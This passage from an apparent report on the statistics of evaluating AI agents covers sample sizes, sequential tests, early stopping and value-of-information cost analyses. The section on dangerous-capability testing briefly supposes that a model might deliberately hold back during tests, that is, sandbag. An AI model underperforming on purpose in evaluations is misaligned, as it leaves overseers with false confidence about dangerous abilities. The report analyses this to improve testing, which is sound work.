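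The best remedy is to collect some data from the new agent. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted benchmark scores for 27 newly released models, using only scores from earlier models and 1, 5 or 10 scores from each new model. Adding a few scores from the new model improved the predictions more than adding more old models did.

An evaluator can also combine the two kinds of evidence statistically. *HiBayES* (2025) describes multilevel Bayesian models for this, including for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Such models pull an uncertain result towards the average of similar ones. For example, suppose earlier agents succeeded 40% of the time and the evaluator gives that history the weight of ten runs. If a new agent succeeds in 8 of its first 10 runs, the combined estimate is 60%. That estimate is sensible for an ordinary agent with a lucky start, but 20 points too low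 for one that really succeeds 80% of the time. Borrowing from earlier agents is most likely to mislead when the new agent is a major release, which is also when people most want an early answer.

### How many full-length runs to keep

The number of full-length runs needed as a check depends on how large an error in the cheap prediction would change the decision. Call that error d, written as a fraction, so that 20 points is 0.2. If the prediction itself is precise and success is near 50%, the power calculation for comparing two agents, adapted to one set of runs, gives a simple rule:

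full-length runs to keep = 2 / d²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting an error of size d. Each run should be on a different long task, chosen at random from the intended work.

| Error to detect | Full-length runs | Cost of runs | 95% interval from these runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 22 | $11,000 | ±21 points |
| 20 points | 50 | $25,000 | ±14 points |
| 10 points | 200 | $100,000 | ±7 points |

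With only 20 long tasks, running each one once can detect prediction errors of about 32 percentage points, and repeating them would help little. When the predicted success rate is close to 100%, a series of flawless runs is a better check.

The last column of the table shows that a check strong enough to detect an important error is already a decent measurement, so a shortcut saves little for one agent at one task length. It saves more when the same check supports many estimates, such as at several task lengths or for a series of small updates to one agent. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends full evaluations when a benchmark starts, at intervals to detect drift, and after a major jump in capability. A new scaffold should also prompt a fresh check, because score predictions carried over badly to unseen scaffolds.

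The evaluator can use the full-length runs to correct the shortcut as well as to test it. The evaluator first uses the shortcut to predict the outcome of every long task, including many that the agent will not attempt. The corrected estimate is the average prediction over all the tasks plus the average of outcome minus prediction in the full-length runs. This estimate is right on average even if the shortcut is biased, as long as the full-length runs were not used to make the predictions. With 50 runs and predictions that explain 40% of the variance in outcomes, the standard error falls from 7.1 to 5.5 points. Achieving the same reduction without the predictions would take about 33 more runs and cost $16,500. If the predictions explain none of the variance, the evaluator should drop them and report the full-length runs alone.

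## Adding runs in stages and stopping early

The plans so far fix the number of runs and how they are divided among tasks before the first run starts. An evaluator who adds runs in stages can use the early results to decide which tasks to repeat and when to stop. This can save a lot of money, but it biases the results if the evaluator analyses them as if the plan had been fixed in advance.

### Putting repeats where outcomes vary

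Suppose the target is the average success rate on a fixed set of M tasks. If pᵢ is the agent's success rate on task i and nᵢ is the number of runs of that task, then

variance of the average = (1/M²) × sum over tasks of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ

Repeating a task reduces the variance a lot if the agent passes it half the time, but not at all if the agent always passes it. For a fixed total number of runs, the variance is smallest when the runs on each task are proportional to the standard deviation of its outcomes, √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). This is called Neyman allocation. When runs differ in cost, the evaluator divides the standard deviation by the square root of the cost per run, so a task whose runs cost four times as much gets half as many runs as another task with the same standard deviation.

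For example, suppose an agent succeeds 98% of the time on seven tasks, 2% of the time on another seven and 50% of the time on six. Running every task six times costs $60,000 and gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. Running the 14 predictable tasks three times each and the other six 13 times each costs the same and lowers the standard error to 2.3 points. Reaching 2.3 points with the same number of runs for every task would take about 172 runs in total and cost another $26,000.

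This helps only when the goal is to measure reliability on these 20 tasks. If they are a sample used to estimate reliability on a wider class of tasks, the same change lowers the standard error only from 9.4 points to 9.3, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

### What a short pilot gets wrong

The evaluator doesn't know the success rates and has to estimate them from a pilot, a few runs of every task. Short pilots give unreliable estimates. Three runs of a task with a 50% success rate all have the same result a quarter of the time, and with an 80% success rate this happens about half the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the task gets few further runs and the mistake probably goes unnoticed.

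Pooling the pilot with the later runs also biases the estimate. Suppose a task gets three pilot runs, then one more if the results are identical or ten more if they are mixed. If the true success rate is 80%, the pooled rate averages 85%, because a pilot with three successes makes up three-quarters of the task's data, while a mixed pilot makes up less than a quarter.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, avoid this bias by averaging the pilot runs and the later runs separately, then combining the two averages with a weight chosen before the evaluation starts. Every task gets at least one new run after the pilot, so both averages are unbiased, and so is their combination.

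A Bayesian model can handle tasks whose pilot runs all gave the same result. It uses data from all the tasks to estimate how much success rates differ between them, and it never treats a task's variance as zero. When the average success rate is near 50%, a task with three identical results gets about half as many further runs as one with mixed results if the intraclass correlation is 0.7, and about four-fifths as many if it is 1/3.

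Shen and colleagues tested the method on six language models and 18 groups of questions in mathematics, science and programming. They generated 1,024 answers per question from each model to establish the success rates, then simulated evaluations with much smaller budgets. The next table shows the average reduction in variance compared with giving every question the same number of runs. The naive method uses the pilot variances without adjustment, even when they are zero.

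| Average runs per task | Pilot runs per task | Bayesian method | Naive method | True rates known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 12.8% | 5.7% | 59.3% |
| 16 | 6 | 19.9% | 7.4% | 60.1% |
| 32 | 10 | 27.0% | 8.1% | 60.5% |
| 64 | 16 or 17 | 33.6% | 8.5% | 60.7% |

(The pilot sizes are for the Bayesian method.)

The evaluator can't get most of the possible gain, because it takes runs to find out which tasks have the most variable results. With eight runs per task, the Bayesian method was worth about 1.4 extra runs per task. On 20 long tasks with a budget of $80,000, those extra runs would add about $14,000, which the method would save if the result carries over from short questions. In one of the 107 combinations of model and question group, the method did worse than an equal split of runs, by at most 2.4%.

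Larger savings reported elsewhere depend on already knowing how much scores vary on each task. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had language models write professional reports on 40 tasks and scored them against experts' criteria. One model's scores ranged from 11 to 64 over 16 attempts at a chemistry task, but only from 82 to 96 on another task. By giving more attempts to the variable tasks and fewer to the stable ones, they cut the average from 16 attempts per task to four, and the cost to a quarter, and judged the results to be just as robust.

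The standard deviation of the overall score was half that of a single attempt per task, but four attempts at every task would also halve it. Wang and colleagues did find that, at every budget, their allocation beat giving each task the same number of attempts. They estimated the variances from 16 attempts at each task by each of four models. Doing the same for 20 long tasks at $500 a run would cost $640,000. The approach therefore makes sense when a benchmark already has many results and the new agents resemble those already tested.

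Cai and Rafi (2022) show in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* that, in experiments comparing a treatment with a control, allocation based on a small pilot can be worse than an even split when the two groups have similar variances or when extreme outcomes are common. Similar variances are likely on tasks of medium difficulty, since the standard deviation is 0.46 at a 30% success rate and 0.50 at 50%. An even split is usually good enough with the three to six repeats per task suggested earlier for long tasks.

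### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An evaluator who sees results in stages is also tempted to stop as soon as they look convincing. Suppose the evaluator compares two equally good agents in five equal batches. After each batch, the evaluator tests all the data so far at the 5% level and stops if the gap is significant.

The first test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The second test includes the first batch, so the two results tend to agree, but in another 3.3% of cases the gap becomes significant only at the second test. The remaining three tests add 2.4%, 1.9% and 1.6%, for a total of about 14%, compared with 23% for five tests on separate data. If testing continues without limit, a false alarm is certain to occur.

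*AnyRank* (2026) addresses the same problem with a method for ranking robot control policies, where trials are also expensive and evaluators want to stop early. Medical trials usually handle it with a group-sequential design, which fixes the number of looks at the data beforehand and uses stricter thresholds. The next table compares the two best-known sets of thresholds for five looks, both of which keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%.

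| Batch | False alarms so far, testing at 5% each time | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds make it very hard to stop after one batch but leave the final test almost as powerful as a single test. A single test with 80% power to detect the difference between success rates of 50% and 60% costs $385,000. With O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, the maximum cost rises to about $396,000, but the average cost falls to about $315,000 if the difference is real. If the agents are equally good, the evaluation nearly always runs to the end. The Pocock thresholds allow the evaluation to stop sooner when the difference is very large, but they raise the maximum cost by 23%, so O'Brien–Fleming is the better default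 for expensive runs.

### Testing after every run

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two specific success rates and lets evaluators check the results after every run. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts it to test whether an agent has got worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model.

Suppose a firm will delegate a class of jobs if the agent succeeds 80% of the time but not if it succeeds 60% of the time, and accepts a 5% risk of error either way. The evaluator keeps a running score, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the results are if the success rate is 80% than if it is 60%. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.29, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.4), or −0.69. The evaluator stops and concludes that the rate is 80% if the score rises above ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and stops and concludes that it is 60% if the score falls below −2.94. Eleven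 successes or five failures in a row at the start end the test.

The average number of runs is the average final score divided by the average change per run. The test ends at the correct boundary 95% of the time, so the average final score is about 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65 in the correct direction. If the true rate is 80%, each run adds 0.092 on average and the test takes about 29 runs. If it is 60%, each run subtracts 0.105 on average and the test takes about 25. In practice the averages are a few runs higher, because the last run usually carries the score past the boundary.

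A fixed sample with the same error rates takes 54 runs and costs $27,000, while the sequential test costs roughly $14,000. The sequential test takes longest when the true rate is between the two candidates. If the true rate is 71%, it averages about 43 runs. A single test can take far more than 54, so the evaluator should set a maximum number of runs and report an inconclusive result if the test reaches it. Bhardwaj likewise adds "inconclusive" to the usual verdicts of pass and fail.

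The calculation assumes independent runs, so a test covering a whole class of jobs must use a different task for each run. Stopping 25 runs early saves another $250,000 in the cost of building tasks, but only if the evaluator builds them as the test proceeds.

The observed success rate is also a poor estimate after an early stop. If the test ends with 11 straight successes, the observed rate is 100%, but the test has shown only that a true rate of 80% fits the results much better than a true rate of 60%.

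### Intervals for looking at any time

An evaluator who wants an estimate but can't commit in advance to when they will check the results can use a confidence sequence. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage only if the number of runs is chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run, with a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true rate, so the evaluator can stop at any point and for any reason. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which evaluates agents in games with hidden information, stops when the interval is narrow enough.

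*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple formula, written here for 95% confidence:

half-width after n runs = √( ln(2/dₙ) / (2n) ), with dₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

Here dₙ is the risk of error allowed at look n, and these risks add up to 5% over an unlimited number of looks. Allowing unlimited looks makes the interval much wider. After 100 runs, it is plus or minus 26 points, compared with about 10 for an ordinary interval at a 50% success rate. Narrowing it to plus or minus 10 points takes about 890 runs, or $445,000. A tighter construction by the statistician Herbert Robbins, tuned for this width, takes about 230 runs, or $115,000, while an ordinary interval takes 96 runs, or $48,000.

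An evaluator who wants a confidence interval of a particular width can calculate the number of runs beforehand and has little reason to use a confidence sequence. A confidence sequence is more useful when someone will watch the results anyway and may stop at any moment, for example because the agent is clearly well below the required success rate.

### Days against dollars

Testing after every run is impractical when runs take days. The next table applies Wald's test of 60% against 80% to runs that last five days, the maximum in METR's speedrun study. The middle row uses the same boundaries but checks them only after every ten runs.

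| Plan | Average runs | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 runs at once | 54 | $27,000 | 5 days |
| Batches of ten | 35 to 43 | $17,500 to $21,500 | 18 to 22 days |
| One run at a time | 25 to 29 | $12,500 to $14,500 | 125 to 145 days |

At $500 a run, making the runs one at a time saves about $13,000 but takes four months longer, by which time the agent may be out of date. Batches of ten save $5,500 to $9,500 and add about two weeks. At that price, most evaluators should probably make all the runs at once. At $10,000 a run, batches would save $110,000 to $190,000, which could easily justify the wait. Batches also lower the error rates, in this case to about 3% or less, because the score often ends well past the boundary.

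Waiting for a pilot to finish also reduces its benefit. In timing tests with an average of eight runs per task, Shen and colleagues found that the wait made the evaluation 34% longer. Starting likely follow-up runs early and discarding any that proved unnecessary cut the increase to 11%. Spreading extra runs evenly over the tasks added only 4%, but provided just 63% of the extra runs needed to match the pilot's gain in precision. The pilot had no clear advantage at this number of runs, but with 16 or more per task, it was worth the delay if follow-up runs started early.

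Within a batch, the evaluator should wait for every run to finish before looking at the results. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents on two benchmarks and found that failed runs were 13% to 83% longer than successful ones. An early look therefore overstates the success rate. For example, if successes take three days and failures take five, every run that has finished by day four is a success.

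### Cutting off runs that look hopeless

Stopping failing runs early can save money because failed runs are long, but it can also lower the measured success rate. If the evaluator stops a share f of the runs that would have succeeded, the measured rate falls from p to p(1 − f), and further runs don't correct the error. For an agent with a 98% success rate, stopping 2% of the runs that would have succeeded about doubles the measured failure rate, from 2% to about 4%.

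*BAGEN* (2026) tested a rule that stops a run when a model judges that the agent can't finish within its budget. With five models as judges, the rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The models were also slow to recognise failure, still predicting success more than 70% of the time after a failing run had used 60% of its budget.

*EarlyEval* uses other agents' runs on the same benchmark to learn to predict success and failure, and stops a run when it can predict either with enough confidence. Wrong predictions of success and failure partly cancel out in the agent's overall success rate. In tests on more than 21,000 recorded runs from three benchmarks, this method saved 13% to 26% of steps and changed an agent's success rate by one to two points on average. Stopping only predicted failures lowered the average score by 0.9 to 2.0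 points in the tests that reported it, and one agent's score by 4.6 points. A less cautious setting saved 63% of steps on SWE-bench Verified, but raised the average error to 4.1 points.

A run that looks likely to succeed can still fail, because an agent can spoil good work. *Termination Lag* (2026) cites research in which coding agents wrote a correct fix and then lost it through later edits. Stopping such a run at the correct fix would count it as a success, even though the full run would have failed.

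The evaluator can remove the bias by letting a random sample of the flagged runs finish. If half of them finish, each success among those counts twice. But this loses much of the saving. Suppose the evaluator flags 40% of runs halfway through, and 5% of the flagged runs would have succeeded. Letting half of the flagged runs finish cuts the cost by 10% but raises the variance by about 8% if the overall success rate is near 50%, so the saving at the same precision is about 3%. If only 1% of the flagged runs would have succeeded, letting a quarter finish saves about 11%. For measuring reliability, letting every run finish is usually better unless the predictions are almost perfect. Early stopping is more useful during development, when an error of a couple of percentage points matters less.

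### How soon a benchmark comparison is settled

In Huang's replays, described earlier, comparing two agents took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, 25% on τ-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified to reach the same conclusion as the full benchmark. At $500 a run, the comparison would cost $88,000 instead of $585,000 on AppWorld, but about $450,000 instead of $500,000 on SWE-bench Verified.

These percentages depend partly on Huang's rules. Huang required at least 95% of bootstrap resamples to agree on which agent was ahead, and each group of tasks, such as those from one code repository, had to be represented roughly in proportion to its size. On SWE-bench Lite, 95% of the tasks had not been enough to determine which agent was ahead, but 75% were enough when Huang required one task fewer from each repository. On AppWorld, the share of tasks needed ranged from 10% to 25%, depending on the required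 level of agreement.

Starting with the cheapest tasks worked badly. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but never covered the different kinds of customer service in the required proportions. In four of the five comparisons where one agent led by more than 5 points, the partial results did not show that lead. This test included only four agents, so it shows that the problem can occur but is weak evidence of how often it does.

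Huang's error rates apply only to the recorded tasks. They also don't cover an evaluator who checks the results after every 5% of the tasks and stops at the first verdict, because the study tested each fraction separately. The method is still useful for planning, because an evaluator can replay old results from a benchmark to choose how many tasks the next comparison should use, provided the new agents differ in performance about as much as the old ones did.

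### Searching for failures

Sometimes the evaluator wants to find serious failures so that developers can fix them, and doesn't need to know how common they are. The evaluator should then repeat tasks where failure is likely and serious, including some that the agent nearly always fails. This differs from estimating an average, where the evaluator should mostly repeat tasks with mixed results.

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested such a search on 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent in 70 airline customer service scenarios from τ-bench. Each scenario had an impact score from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for actions that can't be undone. The paper used Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate. Before each run, the method draws a random value from every distribution, multiplies it by that scenario's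 impact score and picks the scenario with the highest result. Scenarios with few runs have wide distributions, so the method still picks them sometimes. The best version also used features of each scenario, such as whether it involved a payment, to predict failures before the first run.

With 50 runs, this version found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that an allocation made with perfect knowledge of the results would have found, compared with 25% for an even allocation. It used 3% of its runs on the 24 scenarios that never failed, while the even allocation used 34%. The advantage shrank as the number of runs approached the 824 recorded.

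The resulting runs cannot be used to estimate reliability directly. Based on the published costs and failures per dollar, about 44 of the 50 runs in the search failed, compared with about 22 of 50 under the even allocation. Someone who treated the search runs as a random sample would conclude that the agent fails 87% of the time instead of 43%.

The 86% also includes repeated failures of the same scenario, so it doesn't show how many different problems the search found. A developer who needs only one example of each fault should limit the repeats per scenario. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn that a scenario with few runs has not been shown to be safe. An evaluator who needs both a failure rate and a list of faults should first estimate the rate from a random sample, then run the search separately and keep its runs out of the estimate.

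## Deciding whether another long run is worth its cost

More runs make an estimate more precise, but the extra precision is worth paying for only if it might change what someone does. A firm that would delegate eight-hour jobs whether the agent's success rate were 88% or 95% gains nothing from learning which it is. The evaluator can use decision theory to estimate how much the extra information is worth in money, then compare that with the cost of the runs.

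### Break-even reliability

*Break-even reliability* is the success rate at which using the agent and not using it are equally good. If a success is worth G, a failure costs L and the success rate is p, the average value of one use is pG − (1 − p)L. This is zero when

break-even reliability = L / (G + L)

Suppose a firm gains $300 when an agent succeeds and loses $1,200 when it fails, compared with having a person do the job. These illustrative figures include the agent's running costs. The firm breaks even when reliability is 1,200/1,500, or 80%, and each percentage point of reliability changes the average gain per use by $15.

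Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, define the break-even value in this way for any choice between two options whose values change linearly with some unknown quantity. They show that the better option then depends only on the average of the decision maker's beliefs about that quantity. A firm that cares only about average profit and whose best estimate is 82% should therefore delegate whether it thinks the true rate lies between 80% and 84% or between 60% and 95%. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, similarly hold that uncertainty about medical treatments does not affect which one to choose today but does determine whether more research is worth buying.

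### What a run can change

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from data gathered before making it. *Sample size*, a chapter of a textbook on decision theory, credits Raiffa and Schlaifer with the first complete formal treatment of the problem. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains the main quantities for public health. The expected value of perfect information is the gain from removing all uncertainty, so no study can be worth more. The expected value of sample information is the gain from a particular study, and subtracting the study's cost gives its net benefit. The total gain is the gain per person times the number of people the decision affects or, for an AI agent, the gain per use times the number of planned uses.

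The firm can delegate a class of jobs to the agent or keep giving them to people. It needs a prior, which describes its beliefs about the agent's success rate before testing. Suppose the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2, which has an average of 80% and puts 95% of the probability between 52% and 97%. This prior counts as much as ten earlier runs, eight of them successful. Each test run costs $500 and uses a different job drawn at random from the intended work, so the firm doesn't have to build any tasks.

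Because the average is exactly at break-even, delegating the work and keeping it with people are both worth zero on average before any testing. Suppose the firm plans 100 uses and buys one run. The run has an 80% chance of success, which would raise the average to 9/11, or 81.8%. Delegating would then be worth $27 per use, or $2,727 in all. If the run fails, the average drops to 72.7%, so the firm keeps the work with people and gains nothing. The expected gain is 80% of $2,727, or $2,182. After paying $500 for the run, the firm is $1,682 better off on average.

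For n runs, the calculation covers every possible number of successes, s:

expected gain = uses × $1,500 × sum over s of P(s) × max(0, (8 + s)/(10 + n) − 0.8)

P(s) is the probability of s successes when the success rate is drawn from the prior. The fraction is the success rate the firm expects after seeing s successes, and the maximum is zero when the result would lead the firm not to delegate. The next table gives the exact results.

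| Runs | Cost | Gain, 10,000 uses | Net value, 10,000 uses | Gain, 100 uses | Net value, 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $218,182 | $217,682 | $2,182 | $1,682 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $327,273 | $326,273 | $3,273 | $2,273 |
| 3 | $1,500 | $377,622 | $376,122 | $3,776 | $2,276 |
| 10 | $5,000 | $501,548 | $496,548 | $5,015 | $15 |
| 20 | $10,000 | $587,495 | $577,495 | $5,875 | −$4,125 |
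| 40 | $20,000 | $646,844 | $626,844 | $6,468 | −$13,532 |
| 78 | $39,000 | $682,667 | $643,667 | $6,827 | −$32,173 |
| 160 | $80,000 | $703,023 | $623,023 | $7,030 | −$72,970 |
| Perfect information | – | $724,776 | – | $7,248 | – |

The best number of runs is 78 for a project with 10,000 uses and three for one with 100 uses, though two are almost as good for the smaller project. For the larger project, 78 runs provide 94% of the value of perfect information. Anything from 40 to 160 runs gives a net value within about 3% of the maximum, but buying only three would give up more than $250,000.

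A fixed cost, such as setting up the test environment, can make testing not worthwhile, but it doesn't otherwise change the best number of runs. With 100 uses, a setup cost above $2,276 cancels the whole benefit of testing. If the firm also had to build each test task at the illustrative $10,000, the best number of runs for 10,000 uses would fall from 78 to 12. For 100 uses it would be zero, because one task would cost more than perfect information is worth.

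### The square root of the number of uses

Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, proved that the best trial size grows with the square root of the number of patients the result will affect. Their formula charges each trial patient the benefit lost by treating that patient before the answer is known. With a cash price per run instead, it becomes

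best number of runs ≈ √( uses × (G + L) × v × d / (2 × cost per run) )

Here v is the variance of one run at break-even, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and d is the prior density at break-even, which is 3.02 for this firm. For 10,000 uses the formula gives 85 runs, close to the exact 78. For 100 uses it gives about nine, three times the exact number. The formula is more accurate in one example that Stallard and colleagues tested, where the new treatment's success rate has a uniform prior, the existing treatment works half the time, and there are 100 patients in total. The formula gives a trial of ten patients, and the exact best size is nine.

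The number of uses is uncertain because a newer agent may replace the one tested, and even a precise evaluation is worth much less if that happens before the evaluation ends. Stallard and colleagues show that the expected number of patients can take the place of a fixed number when a new treatment could arrive at any time with a constant probability. If each use of an agent has a 1% chance of being the last before it is replaced, the firm should plan for about 100 uses, even if it hopes for thousands.

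### When the prior is far from break-even

The firm in the example gains a lot from testing because it starts out with no preference between its options. The next table repeats the calculation for other priors, still at $500 a run.

| Prior | Average | Perfect information, 10,000 uses | Best number of runs, 10,000 uses | Net value, 10,000 uses | Best number of runs, 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
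| Beta(5, 5) | 50% | $11,000 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 70% | $241,000 | 72 | $167,000 | 0 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 80% | $725,000 | 78 | $644,000 | 3 |
| Beta(9, 1) | 90% | $161,000 | 48 | $106,000 | 0 |
| Beta(19, 1) | 95% | $8,600 | 0 | – | 0 |

As the prior moves away from break-even, the net value of testing falls much faster than the best number of runs, until testing is no longer worthwhile. With a prior of 50% or 95%, a sample big enough to have a fair chance of changing the firm's decision costs more than the change would be worth.

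Valuing runs one at a time can give the wrong answer. With the 70% prior, the firm would delegate only after at least six straight successes, so none of the first five runs could change its decision, and each is worthless when judged alone. Yet 72 runs together have a gain of about $203,000. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that the value of pass/fail samples rises in uneven steps and can have several local peaks. They recommend calculating the net value for a range of sample sizes, which a computer can do almost instantly.

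Once some results are in, the updated beliefs become the new prior. Suppose the firm with the 80% prior has made 20 runs. If 16 succeeded, its average estimate of the success rate is still 80%, and the next run alone is worth about $77,000 for 10,000 uses. If 19 succeeded, the average is 90%, and it would take four failures in a row to change the decision, so the firm can reasonably stop.

### Errors that more runs cannot reduce

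All of these calculations assume that the tests measure the success rate the firm will actually experience. Faulty scoring, unrepresentative tasks or a wrong curve shape can shift every result in the same direction. An estimate's distance from the truth is its chance deviation from its own average plus the distance between that average and the truth, which is the bias. Chance deviations average zero, so squaring the sum and averaging gives

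total squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the true success rate is about 80% and the bias is 5 percentage points.

| Runs | Cost | Chance error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $8,000 | 10 points | 11.2 points |
| 64 | $32,000 | 5 points | 7.1 points |
| 256 | $128,000 | 2.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,024 | $512,000 | 1.25 points | 5.2 points |

Going from 64 runs to 256 costs $96,000 and cuts the total error from 7.1 points to 5.6. Halving the bias while staying at 64 runs gives the same reduction. A reasonable rule is to stop adding runs once the chance error is half the likely bias, because even unlimited further runs could then reduce the total error by only about 11%.

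Biases of this size are easy to produce. METR estimates that using the arithmetic mean of human times instead of the geometric mean would increase its averages by about 25%. With the slope of 0.6 per doubling used earlier, a 25% change in task lengths shifts a success rate near 80% at a given length by about 3 percentage points. Beyond about 170 runs, chance error is smaller than this shift. The choice of tasks can matter far more. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. A firm that needs agents to click through unfamiliar programs could make thousands of runs on coding tasks without discovering this weakness.

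Value-of-information methods can also compare further runs with a review of the scoring. Jackson and colleagues define the expected value of partial perfect information as the expected gain from learning one uncertain input exactly. Suppose the firm with 10,000 planned uses has made its 78 runs and seen 67 successes, so it estimates the success rate at 85%. It then decides there is a 30% chance that the scoring rule is too lenient and the true rate is 10 points below the measured one. Its best estimate falls to 82%, so it would still delegate. But if the scoring is faulty, delegating loses about $72 per use. Finding out beforehand would let the firm avoid that loss, which is worth 30% of $72 on each of 10,000 uses, or about $215,000.

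Having an expert spend two hours checking each of the 67 successes would cost about $20,000, at the $150 an hour METR assumed for a junior researcher. Another 78 runs with the same scoring rule would cost $39,000 and be worth only about $41,000.

A review also needs a large enough sample. If the expert checks 20 successes and finds nothing wrong, up to 14% of successes could still be false at 95% confidence, so a measured success rate of 85% could have a true value as low as 73%.

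Hardy and colleagues advise evaluators to decide what a score should mean, find what limits its reliability and spend the money there. They project that this could cut the cost of ranking models across varied work by up to 83%.

### Very unequal or irreversible errors

Break-even reliability rises with the cost of a failure. If a success is still worth $300, break-even reliability is 99% when a failure costs $29,700 and 99.9% when it costs $299,700. Showing that an agent meets the 99.9% threshold means ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand, which takes about 3,000 runs without a failure and costs $1.5 million.

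Failures also differ in severity. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, points out that ordinary accuracy scores treat an agent that returns results in the wrong format the same as one that deletes a production database. On τ-bench's customer service tasks, a check of the transcripts found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the final scores would not have shown.

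Rare disasters can account for most of the average cost of a failure. Suppose 99 in 100 failures cost the firm $1,200 and the other costs $1 million. The average failure then costs $11,188, and break-even reliability rises from 80% to 97.4%. Test runs are a poor way to discover such disasters, because 80 runs with 16 failures have only a 15% chance of including even one. The firm would do better to study what the agent has permission to do. A backup or a spending limit that makes the disaster impossible brings break-even reliability back to about 80%, and could easily be cheaper than demonstrating 97.4% reliability.

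The costs of the two kinds of error are even more unequal in tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer must decide whether to add safeguards against a model's use in cyberattacks before releasing it. The safeguards cost $1 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $100 million of harm on average. The developer should leave them out only if the probability that the model is dangerous is below 1%.

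To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a dangerous model succeeds in 10% of long attack tasks, that a safe one never does, and that the developer initially sees a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. A single success in testing would show that the model is dangerous. The probability that a dangerous model fails n independent runs in a row is 0.9ⁿ, so it takes 31 straight failures to bring the probability of danger below 1%. At that point, leaving out the safeguards is barely better than keeping them. The best number of runs is 79, which costs $39,500 and has an expected net value of about $756,000.

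That result depends on the test being able to reveal the danger. It might not if the scaffold is too weak or the model deliberately holds back. If there is a 1% chance that a dangerous model would fail every run for such a reason, the value of the test drops by almost $200,000. If the chance is above about 4%, no number of failed runs can justify leaving out the safeguards. A developer in this position should spend its money on better ways of drawing out the model's abilities, because repeating a test that can't reveal the danger only adds false confidence.

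If the release can't be reversed, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, the estimate of harm has to include any harm that occurs after the mistake is discovered. If the release is an ordinary service that the developer can withdraw the next day, a wrong decision does much less harm, so far fewer runs are worth paying for.

### Expected value or a fixed confidence requirement

Many organisations would use a simpler rule, such as delegating only if the tests show a success rate above 80% with 95% confidence. Raiffa and Schlaifer derided such conventions, saying that most statisticians treated 0.05 and 0.95 "with the same superstitious awe that is usually reserved for the number 13".

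In the worked example, the expected-value rule calls for delegating if at least 63 of the 78 runs succeeded, while an exact test at the conventional 95% confidence level requires at least 69. There is a 24% chance of getting 63 to 68 successes, which is enough for the expected-value rule but not for the test. Not delegating in those cases lowers the expected gain by about $131,000, from $683,000 to $552,000.

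In return, the firm makes fewer costly mistakes. An agent with a true success rate of 75%, which would lose the firm $750,000 over 10,000 uses, passes the expected-value rule 15% of the time but the fixed requirement only 0.3% of the time. For a firm that can absorb the loss, this protection costs more than it saves on average, because the prior already accounts for the chance of a bad agent. But a firm that would go bankrupt from such a loss isn't trying to maximise average profit and has good reason to be stricter.

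The expected-value rule is also weak when the people who choose the prior have a stake in the result. In the table of priors, an enthusiast who starts at 95% would delegate without testing and a sceptic who starts at 50% would refuse without testing, so neither would pay for a run that might settle their disagreement. A fixed requirement makes both look at data. It also suits cases where the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Princeton University cites aviation, where aircraft systems must meet set reliability targets for each category of consequence before they enter service.

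The two approaches also treat early stopping differently. If an evaluator checks the results repeatedly and may stop early, a confidence level holds only if the plan accounts for those checks, as sequential tests do. Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that, for a decision maker with a stated prior, 16 successes in 20 runs are the same evidence whether the evaluator planned 20 runs or ran out of money, as long as the reason for stopping gives no further information about the success rate. This is convenient inside a firm, but less so for an outside reader who doesn't share the prior.

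A compromise is to base the confidence level on the stakes and commit to it publicly before testing. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* does this for trials in rare diseases, choosing the sample size and significance level together from the benefits and harms to patients. Expected value seems the better guide for a firm's reversible decisions about its own work, but a requirement fixed beforehand is safer for certification and when outsiders could be harmed.

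### Testing or limited deployment

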